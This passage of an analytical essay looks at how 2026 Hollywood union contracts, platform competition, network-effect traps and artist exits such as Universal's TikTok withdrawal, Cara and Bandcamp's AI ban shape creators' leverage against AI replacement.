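The 2026 actors' contract addresses AI-generated characters. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) defines a "Synthetic" as one that plays a role for which the producer has hired no human performer. It must also look like a real performer but not be recognisable as any particular one. It can't be voiced by a human, so a generated face with a human actor's voice falls outside the definition.

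Producers agreed that they do not intend to use a Synthetic in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that it adds this value even compared with a digital replica of a real actor, and they must notify the union and bargain over each use. RedShark News (2026) reports that union leaders expect these rules to confine Synthetics to a few unusual cases.

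That depends on what arbitrators accept as value. A creature that no human could play would presumably qualify, but a producer might also argue that a cheaper cast paid for better special effects. The penalty could matter more than the wording. If a producer who broke the rule owed only the $50,000 an actor would have cost, breaking it would cost little more than hiring the actor, but the contract lets arbitrators award more.

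Video-game performers have no comparable protection. Their contract covers replicas that are "objectively identifiable" as a specific performer. *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, concludes that unidentifiable AI-generated performances appear to be exempt. During the talks, the union had pointed out that most of its members play characters who neither look nor sound like them, and that companies often blend several people's movements. The employers rejected its proposal to use work contracts and other business records to establish whose performance a replica came from.

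### Training on old work

The unions have won least on AI training. The 2023 writers' contract only reserved the guild's right to argue that studios could not use scripts to train AI. The 2026 contract, as summarised by the WGA (2026), requires companies to notify the guild when they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but cannot block it.

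The actors' version has similar limits. It applies when an unaffiliated company pays a producer for permission to train a publicly available system, so a studio that trained a private model on its own films would not have to notify the union under it. Such a studio could rely on its archive for income, much as an oil state relies on oil.

Writers have few other ways to stop AI companies from training on their scripts, because the studios usually own the copyright. According to its magazine, Written By, the guild has therefore urged the studios to act against companies that do this without permission. A lawsuit might protect writers for a while, but the studio could also settle it by selling a licence.

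### What the contracts add to creators' leverage

By the formula given earlier, a studio will concede at most the revenue it would lose by replacing its creators plus the cost of replacing them. The contracts mainly raise the cost of replacement, through replica fees, full pay for work on AI drafts, and damages for misusing Synthetics. The lost revenue depends on whether audiences care if an actor is human, which no contract can change.

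In the earlier example, a company with revenue of 100 would pay creators at most 11 once it could use AI to keep 90 per cent of that revenue at a cost of 1. If a contract added 20 to the cost of replacing them, the limit would rise to 31. Creators who had been getting 30 could then keep getting it for as long as the contract lasted and the company stayed bound by it.

In 2023 no AI system could write a good season of television or stand in for a cast, so the unions did not yet need this protection and the studios gave up little by agreeing to restrict AI. Their concessions are therefore weak evidence that unions could win the same terms once AI worked well. But the studios refused to ban AI or to stop training on scripts, which suggests that they expected AI to become useful.

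The directors' union won stronger wording without a strike. According to the DGA (2026), its new contract renews a 2023 rule that a person must do a director's work, and gives directors control over AI-generated footage. This concession may have cost studios little, because a film usually has only one director. Requiring a person for every small acting role would cost much more.

### Lasting protection or a weaker position each time

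Crabtree-Ireland is hopeful. In an interview with America's Work Force (2026), a labour programme, he said the 2023 strike established that performers must control the use of their faces, voices and performances, and that the 2026 contract builds on that principle. The record so far supports him. Within three years, the union closed the gap that had allowed replicas to be used during a strike, without striking again. Advertisers also agreed to rules on consent and payment for AI in 2025, in a contract that SAG-AFTRA (2025) says 96.9 per cent of voters approved.

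The World Socialist Web Site (2026) argues that the actors gave away too much. Hollywood contracts usually last three years, but the 2026 ones last four. The site says the longer term removes the threat of a strike in the years when studios are expected to replace the most workers. The site is hostile to the union's leadership, but its worry follows from the formula. If AI improves enough by 2030 for studios to keep most of their revenue without actors, a strike will threaten them much less than it did in 2023.

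The same reasoning can also favour a longer contract. If creators' leverage is falling, they gain by fixing good terms for as long as possible. Suppose the most that studios would concede falls from 65 in 2026 to 40 in 2029 and 20 in 2030. A contract that secures 30 until mid-2030 protects creators for longer than one they must renegotiate in 2029. The strike threat they give up in 2029 would still have some value, but less than in 2026.

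*SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios in bid to avoid strikes* reports that the writers also received $321 million for their health fund in exchange for accepting the extra year. According to the guild's summary, $280 million of this comes from new company contributions. Members still have to pay higher premiums, and from 2027 they must earn more to qualify for cover.

Pay rises in the new contracts were smaller than in 2023. The actors' minimum rates rose by 3 per cent in the first year, compared with 7 per cent in the first year of the 2023 contract, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026). The writers' rates rose by only 1.5 per cent at first. The smaller rises could mean that the unions had less leverage, but AI need not be the reason. The studios had been making fewer programmes, inflation had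 fallen since 2022, and the writers put much of their effort into saving the health fund.

The mood had also changed. The writers reached a deal after about three weeks of talks, which Fortune (2026) called a surprise, and AP reported that an actors' walkout never seemed likely. Both sides may have wanted to avoid another shutdown. It is hard to tell from outside whether a union avoided a strike because the studios offered good terms or because it couldn't sustain one.

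When a union contract expires, American labour law generally requires the employer to keep most of its terms in place while the two sides negotiate a new one. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can impose its final offer. The union can respond with a strike, so the contract's protections ultimately depend on whether a strike would still hurt the employer.

The greater danger is that a contract stays in force but protects fewer jobs each year. Minimum pay rules set the least a studio can pay an actor, but they don't require it to hire any. If a studio replaces a crowd with generated figures that don't count as Synthetics, or makes fewer films with human casts, it can follow every clause and still employ far fewer people. Staffing rules can prevent this for writers on a particular series, but they can't make a studio commission the series.

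### People outside the contracts

These protections cover only work under union contracts. Where local law allows, a non-union performer can sign away the use of her voice for a single fee, and a company outside the AMPTP can cast a synthetic actor without consulting SAG-AFTRA. Micro-dramas, very short serials made for phone screens, are also only partly covered. If AMPTP members begin making them more than experimentally, the union can ask for talks. If those fail, it can publish recommendations for performers who negotiate alone.

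A rule that helps one group of performers may do little for another. From July 2027, studios will need an actor's consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language. An American actor could then refuse to let a replica dub her into German. But if she agreed, the German actor who usually dubs her would lose the job, and he would have no say under this rule.

If synthetic performers spread through non-union micro-dramas but remained rare in similar union productions, that would suggest the contracts were working. Researchers would also have to measure how much union and non-union work was being made, because studios could use only human performers in union productions while moving most production to work the contracts don't cover.

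### What to look for in the next round

The video-game contract ends first, in October 2028, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. If early contracts secure lasting protection, performers should be able to keep their right to suspend consent, and perhaps extend it to real-time speech, without accepting worse pay. If performers' position is weakening, companies should be able to win looser consent rules or lower replica fees, especially if they can show that they could finish games during a strike.

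Performers could keep excellent rights over work that has mostly disappeared, so the contract terms alone won't settle how much leverage they have. Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must tell performers how it used their replicas. The union could combine these reports with recording schedules to compare how many lines came from people and how many from replicas.

Suppose people recorded all 30,000 lines of a typical large game in 2025. If they record 27,000 in 2028 and paid replicas speak the other 3,000, the contract will have protected most of the work and brought in payment for the rest. If they record only 9,000, replicas speak 3,000 and unidentifiable AI voices speak 18,000, performers will have lost most of their work even though the contract protected their voices.

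For film and television, the test comes in 2030. The best sign of lasting leverage would be studios accepting stricter limits on Synthetics even though audiences were happily watching them elsewhere. If audiences still disliked synthetic actors, that dislike alone could explain why studios accepted the limits. The number of human speaking parts per hour of finished drama would be more informative than the total number of acting jobs, because Hollywood was already shrinking before studios could generate a convincing actor.

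## Whether leaving and competition break the analogy

A listener can cancel a music subscription in a few minutes, while a strike takes months to organise. Few citizens can leave an oil state that easily, which is one reason to doubt that a cultural platform could treat people as an oil state does. Competition is another reason, because if every firm can generate songs cheaply, perhaps none will earn the rent that lets an oil state ignore its people.

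### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman defined two ways people respond when they are unhappy with an organisation. Voice is complaining while remaining a member or customer, in the hope of improving matters, and exit is taking one's business elsewhere. A newspaper subscriber can use voice by writing to the editor to complain, or exit by cancelling.

Hirschman later explained that *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* treated leaving as generally involving no sacrifice unless a customer feels loyal, whereas complaining takes time, effort and perhaps money. People who can leave easily may therefore never complain. The first to go are often those who care most about quality and would have complained most effectively. Hirschman warned, in a passage quoted in CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Government as economic actor*, that their rapid exit "paralyzes voice by depriving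 it of its principal agents". If the most demanding parents move their children to private schools, for example, the state schools they leave may get worse. According to Washington Monthly, he also thought the people running a "lazy monopoly" might be glad to give their most awkward critics somewhere else to go.

One of Albert Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway in the 1960s. An article quoted by skybrian, in *Exit, voice, or loyalty… what should we do when things go wrong?*, describes how trucks won the business of carrying peanuts to the ports, despite poor roads and an 800-mile journey. The railway did not improve, because the state covered its losses. Angry shippers could have lobbied the government, but they had already switched to trucks. Like a rentier state, the railway had money that did not come from the people it served. Exit is a more serious threat to a subscription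 service, which loses income whenever someone cancels.

Even there, exit by listeners can weaken musicians. The earlier platform would concede at most 11 to its creators because replacing them would cost it 1 and drive away 10 of its 100 subscribers, who each pay 1. If 8 of those 10 have already moved to a small service that promises human music, replacing the creators would drive away only 2 more, and the most the platform would concede falls to 3. The small service now has 8 to share with its own musicians, but musicians who still depend on the large platform have lost most of their leverage.

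Woodcock applies Hirschman's warning to markets like this, in which a few large companies keep most customers and small rivals attract the activists. The problem is less serious if people join the small service without leaving the large one, because they can still complain to the large one and threaten to cancel.

### If anyone can generate the songs

Oil producers compete with one another, but a country whose oil is cheap to extract still earns rent because its rivals cannot copy its geology. A music service's rivals, however, may be able to copy its AI-made catalogue. The numbers below are invented for a case in which subscribers don't mind who made the music.

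A streaming service charges $10 a month, pays $6 to musicians and needs the other $4 for its other costs and an ordinary return for its investors. A music generator would cost it 50 cents per subscriber.

| | Price | Payment to musicians | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human music | $10.00 | $6.00 | None |
| Only this service has the generator | $10.00 | None | $5.50 |
| Every rival has one too | $4.50 | None | None |

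In the last case, any service that kept charging $10 would lose its subscribers to one charging $9, and the price would keep falling until it only covered costs. Subscribers would get the whole saving. No service would have spare money that let it ignore them, so the analogy would fail for audiences. It would still hold for musicians, who lose the same $6 whether or not the services compete.

One reader of Drago's essay raised an objection of this kind about AI companies themselves. Oil in the ground has a roughly known value that its owner's actions barely change. An AI company's model loses value as soon as a rival builds a better or cheaper one, so the company must spend its income on keeping up and can't live off rent. The objection assumes that no company gets far enough ahead to shut out its rivals permanently.

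This did not reassure the reader. A rentier with plenty of money might not bother to take a poor person's potato field, but companies competing for every resource would want the land. Something similar could happen in culture. A comfortable record label can keep a few unprofitable jazz musicians out of pride or habit, but a label whose rivals have all cut their costs may not be able to afford them, even if its managers love jazz. Drago similarly says that competitors will crush a company that refuses to replace its staff.

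### Who could still collect rent

When songs are cheap, the other things listeners need become more valuable. If all the services in the example could reach listeners only through one company's app, that company could charge the services up to $5.50 per subscriber. The subscription price would return to $10, and the app's owner would receive nearly all the money that musicians used to get. The AI content farms are already in a similar position, because they rely on Google for much of their traffic.

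A recommendation system can be just as valuable a bottleneck, because a listener choosing among millions of similar songs will probably play what the service suggests. The owner of the best generator could also collect the rent, but only while rivals had nothing as good and staying ahead cost less than it earned. Competition among publishers therefore doesn't rule out a rentier, though the rentier may be a company that publishes nothing. It matters who receives the money, as it did with oil, which was little help to many autocrats until their governments took the rent from Western companies.

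Music streaming looks fairly competitive to a listener. *The Value of Silence* puts Spotify's market share at more than 30 per cent, and YouTube, Tencent, Apple Music and Amazon Music at between 12 and 15 per cent each. If Spotify's recommendations became noticeably worse, a subscriber could switch to another service.

### Why people stay on platforms they dislike

People may stay on a platform even when they have an alternative. One reason is switching costs, which are what a person loses by moving, such as saved playlists or followers. A network effect, which makes a service more valuable to each user as more people use it, can keep people on a platform even without switching costs.

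In the following example, everyone has the same preferences, and *s* is the share of other people who use the platform. Well-being is relative to a world without the platform, which counts as 0. A user gets −3 + *s*, since the platform is more fun when more of her friends are there. A non-user gets −5*s*, since she misses more of what her friends are talking about when more of them use it.

| Share of others on the platform | Her well-being if she stays | If she leaves |
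|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | −2 | −5 |
| 75 per cent | −2.25 | −3.75 |
| 50 per cent | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 25 per cent | −2.75 | −1.25 |
| None | −3 | 0 |

When everyone is on the platform, each person has a payoff of −2. They would all prefer to leave together, which would raise it to 0, but anyone who leaves alone gets −5, so nobody leaves. More than half must go before the rest want to follow. If leaving also has a switching cost of 1, more than two-thirds must go first, although everyone would still be better off if they all left.

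### What students would pay to be rid of TikTok

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for this pattern among American college students. More than 1,000 students took part, according to their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). The researchers asked each user how much money she would need to deactivate her account for four weeks. They told students that they would later draw a price at random and offer it only to those who had asked for that amount or less, so a student who exaggerated risked missing an offer she would have accepted.

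The researchers then asked students the same question, but told them to assume that the other participants at the university would also be asked to quit. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all the participants to deactivate their accounts together.

| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users would need this to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users would need this to quit if others were also asked to | $39 | $37 |
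| Users would pay this for everyone to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| The same, counting students who did not use the platform | $43 | $9 |

The third row suggests that, on average, users would have been happier without the service, though a company that looked only at the first row would conclude that they valued it highly. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. Only 5 per cent of the students wanted to live in a world without Maps, which the researchers included as a non-social comparison.

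The result is stronger for the average user than for most users. Only 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on its existence, so the average was below zero because a minority felt strongly. For TikTok the figure was 60 per cent, but only 33 per cent of its users said they would prefer a world without it when the researchers asked them directly. Students on one campus also see the same people every day, so they may fear missing out more than older adults do. Some members of the research team have founded a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have an interest in the finding.

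The experiment is evidence that people can keep using a platform that doesn't serve them well. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can gain users by making life without its product worse. For instance, TikTok hides comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads. The researchers are not sure that breaking up a large platform would help, because several smaller ones could create the same fear. Rules that let people on rival services see one another's posts would address it more directly, but a US Senate bill to require this, introduced in May 2025, was still in committee when they wrote.

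The students' fear was mostly about other people, so AI might weaken this kind of trap. If TikTok replaced its human creators with videos generated for each viewer, friends would no longer see the same videos in their feeds, and users might find it easier to leave one at a time. This is only an inference, and friends could still share their favorite videos on the platform. Music services are already easier to leave, because a song sounds the same whether or not anyone else subscribes, and software can often move a listener's playlists to a rival.

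### Universal's three months off TikTok

When its licence with TikTok ended on 31 January 2024, Universal Music Group withdrew its catalogue, which Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music and TikTok strike new licensing deal* puts at about 4 million songs. TikTok muted millions of existing videos, according to Republic Asia's *TikTok reaches new music licensing agreement with Universal Music*. In March the withdrawal spread to songs that Universal published but other companies had recorded, so it also affected musicians who had no part in the dispute.

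In an open letter reproduced by Hypebot, Universal accused TikTok of letting AI-generated recordings flood the platform and of "sponsoring artist replacement by AI". Universal also claimed that TikTok had selectively removed the music of developing artists, as Meyer (2024) reports in *Universal's fury will have a major impact on TikTok*. If true, TikTok put pressure on Universal through the musicians the platform could most easily do without. TikTok replied, in a statement carried by Bandwagon (2024), that Universal was walking away from free promotion to more than a billion users.

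Universal could afford to leave because TikTok supplied only about 1 per cent of its revenue, roughly $111 million a year. Its losses elsewhere are disputed. Billboard's *Is UMG's TikTok Ban Hurting Its U.S. Streaming Numbers?* (2024) found no clear evidence after two months that Universal's American market share had suffered. *The Value of Silence* compared 235,741 tracks from the three major labels and found no significant change in overall streams of Universal's music. Tracks that had been on TikTok gained 2 to 3 per cent on Spotify and YouTube, apparently because people who could no longer hear them on TikTok played them on those services instead. Tracks that had never been on TikTok lost about 2 per cent, perhaps because fewer people discovered the artists.

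The May 2026 revision of *Does TikTok Promote or Cannibalize Music Streaming?* (Winkler, Hotz-Behofsits and colleagues, 2024) examines the same withdrawal but reaches the opposite conclusion, that leaving TikTok reduced Spotify streams of Universal's songs. Winkler and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to averaging. If nine songs with 100 streams each gain 3 per cent and one hit with 10,000 streams loses 5 per cent, the average song gains 2.2 per cent, but total streams fall by 4.3 per cent. In their data, the most-used tenth of songs accounted for 96 per cent of the TikTok videos made with music, and the losses were concentrated among such hits. *The Value of Silence* reports checks meant to rule out this explanation, so the question is still open.

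That paper also estimates that staying off TikTok would have earned Universal a net $317 million a year from Spotify alone, which looks too high. If $111 million was 1 per cent of Universal's revenue, the total was about $11 billion. Streaming supplies about 84 per cent of labels' revenue and Spotify has about 30 per cent of streaming, so Universal would earn roughly $2.8 billion a year from Spotify. A 3 per cent gain on that would be about $84 million, less than TikTok was already paying.

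The two companies settled in early May 2024. In a joint announcement, published by TikTok (2024), they promised better pay, protections concerning generative AI and cooperation in removing unauthorised AI-generated music, but gave no figures. Universal Music Group (2026) announced a further agreement in May 2026 that extended the AI commitments.

Withholding work therefore won something, but the company that withheld it had about a third of the recorded music market. Even so, Taylor Swift, one of its biggest stars and the owner of her recordings, had her music back on TikTok several weeks before the deal. The substitutes available to TikTok were also mostly other people's songs. Winkler and colleagues found that only a few users who made videos switched to music from other labels. If users could have generated a convincing imitation of the missing song, TikTok might have held out longer.

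### Artists who moved to Cara

Individual artists have much less to withhold. The photographer Jingna Zhang founded Cara, an image-sharing app that bans AI-generated pictures and promises not to train AI on users' work. When artists learned in mid-2024 that Meta was training AI on public Instagram posts, Cara grew from 40,000 users to 700,000 in a week, according to PetaPixel's *Cara App, an Anti-AI and Instagram Alternative, Explodes in Popularity* (2024). By mid-July it had more than a million.

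These people joined Cara, but many of them may not have left Instagram. It's Nice That's *Why the rush for a new creative social media* notes that it is hard to track how many deleted their accounts. The Publish Press puts Instagram's monthly users at over 2 billion, so even if a million artists had left, Instagram would have lost about one user in 2,000. The loss would have mattered to Instagram only if many other people had followed them off the platform.

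Artists who switched apps also had to build a new audience, which ordinary viewers don't have to do. Fast Company's *This app went viral. Now it's struggling with success* (2024) quotes the illustrator Abigail Larson, who gained 20,000 followers on Cara in two weeks but said that plenty of artists were exhausted by the prospect of starting over. Zhang expected hosting to cost $660,000 a year, or about 66 cents per user, and was reluctant to charge for access because she wanted the app to benefit as many people as possible. Her small team, which could barely pay for its servers, now received some of the voice that Instagram had ignored, including what she described as angry and abusive messages from artists about bugs and missing features.

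Growth seems to have slowed since. AppGoblin's *Cara*, a third-party estimate, put total Android installations at about 715,000 in February 2026, with about 1,700 new ones a week.

### Bandcamp's ban

Bandcamp, where musicians sell recordings directly to fans, banned music made "wholly or in substantial part by AI" in January 2026, without waiting for its musicians to leave. It also banned any use of AI to impersonate other artists (Ars Technica, *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform*, 2026). These rules are stricter than Deezer's filter, which leaves the choice to listeners. Bandcamp asks users to report suspicious tracks and, according to Blunt Magazine, reserves the right to remove music on suspicion alone. It could therefore also remove music by humans that sounds artificial.

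CMS's *AI-Generated Music* (2026) quotes Bandcamp's general manager calling it an "artist first platform". Bandcamp has a financial reason to put artists first. Its statement, reproduced in FlowingData's *Bandcamp bans generative AI music* (2026), describes a community in which fans support artists directly, and a fan who pays to support a musician has little reason to pay for a track made without one. Bandcamp would probably lose most of its revenue if its musicians left, so its ban on generative AI music fits the premise that institutions serve those they depend on.

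It is unclear how many musicians or listeners have moved to Bandcamp because of the ban. CDM asked at the time whether the ban was more symbolic than practical. The ban's effect on other platforms depends on whether fans cancel their subscriptions there or keep them and occasionally buy an album from Bandcamp.

### Whose departure hurts, and what would settle the question

Audiences who leave can hurt any platform that depends on subscriptions or advertising, whether people or software made its catalogue, but creators who leave can hurt only a platform that needs them. The two kinds of exit overlap on Instagram, because when an artist deletes her account, advertisers also lose a viewer.

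For creators, the most useful fact would be how many people follow them. Researchers could take a sample of artists who stopped posting on Instagram and compare how much time their followers spent there before and after with the time spent by followers of similar artists who stayed. If the followers hardly changed their habits, Instagram could lose the artists at little cost. For audiences, prices, fees and cancellations would be more informative:

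| What to measure | Result if competition protects audiences | Result if someone is collecting rent |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription prices after services replace musicians | They fall by about as much as the services save | They stay the same while someone's profits rise |
| What apps and feeds charge publishers for access | Close to the cost of providing it | It rises as the content gets cheaper to make |
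| What AI labs charge for a generator | Close to the cost of running and improving it | Well above that cost for years |
| Cancellations after a service gets worse | Many people leave within months | People complain but stay |

Prices alone could mislead researchers, because a service might spend its savings on better sound or live concerts instead of charging less. An advertising-funded service has no price to cut, so researchers would have to count its advertisements. They would also need to check whether the savings went to other companies. If Spotify replaced its background playlists with generated tracks and its profits stayed flat, competition might have forced it to pass the savings on to subscribers, or the company that supplied the generator might have taken them.
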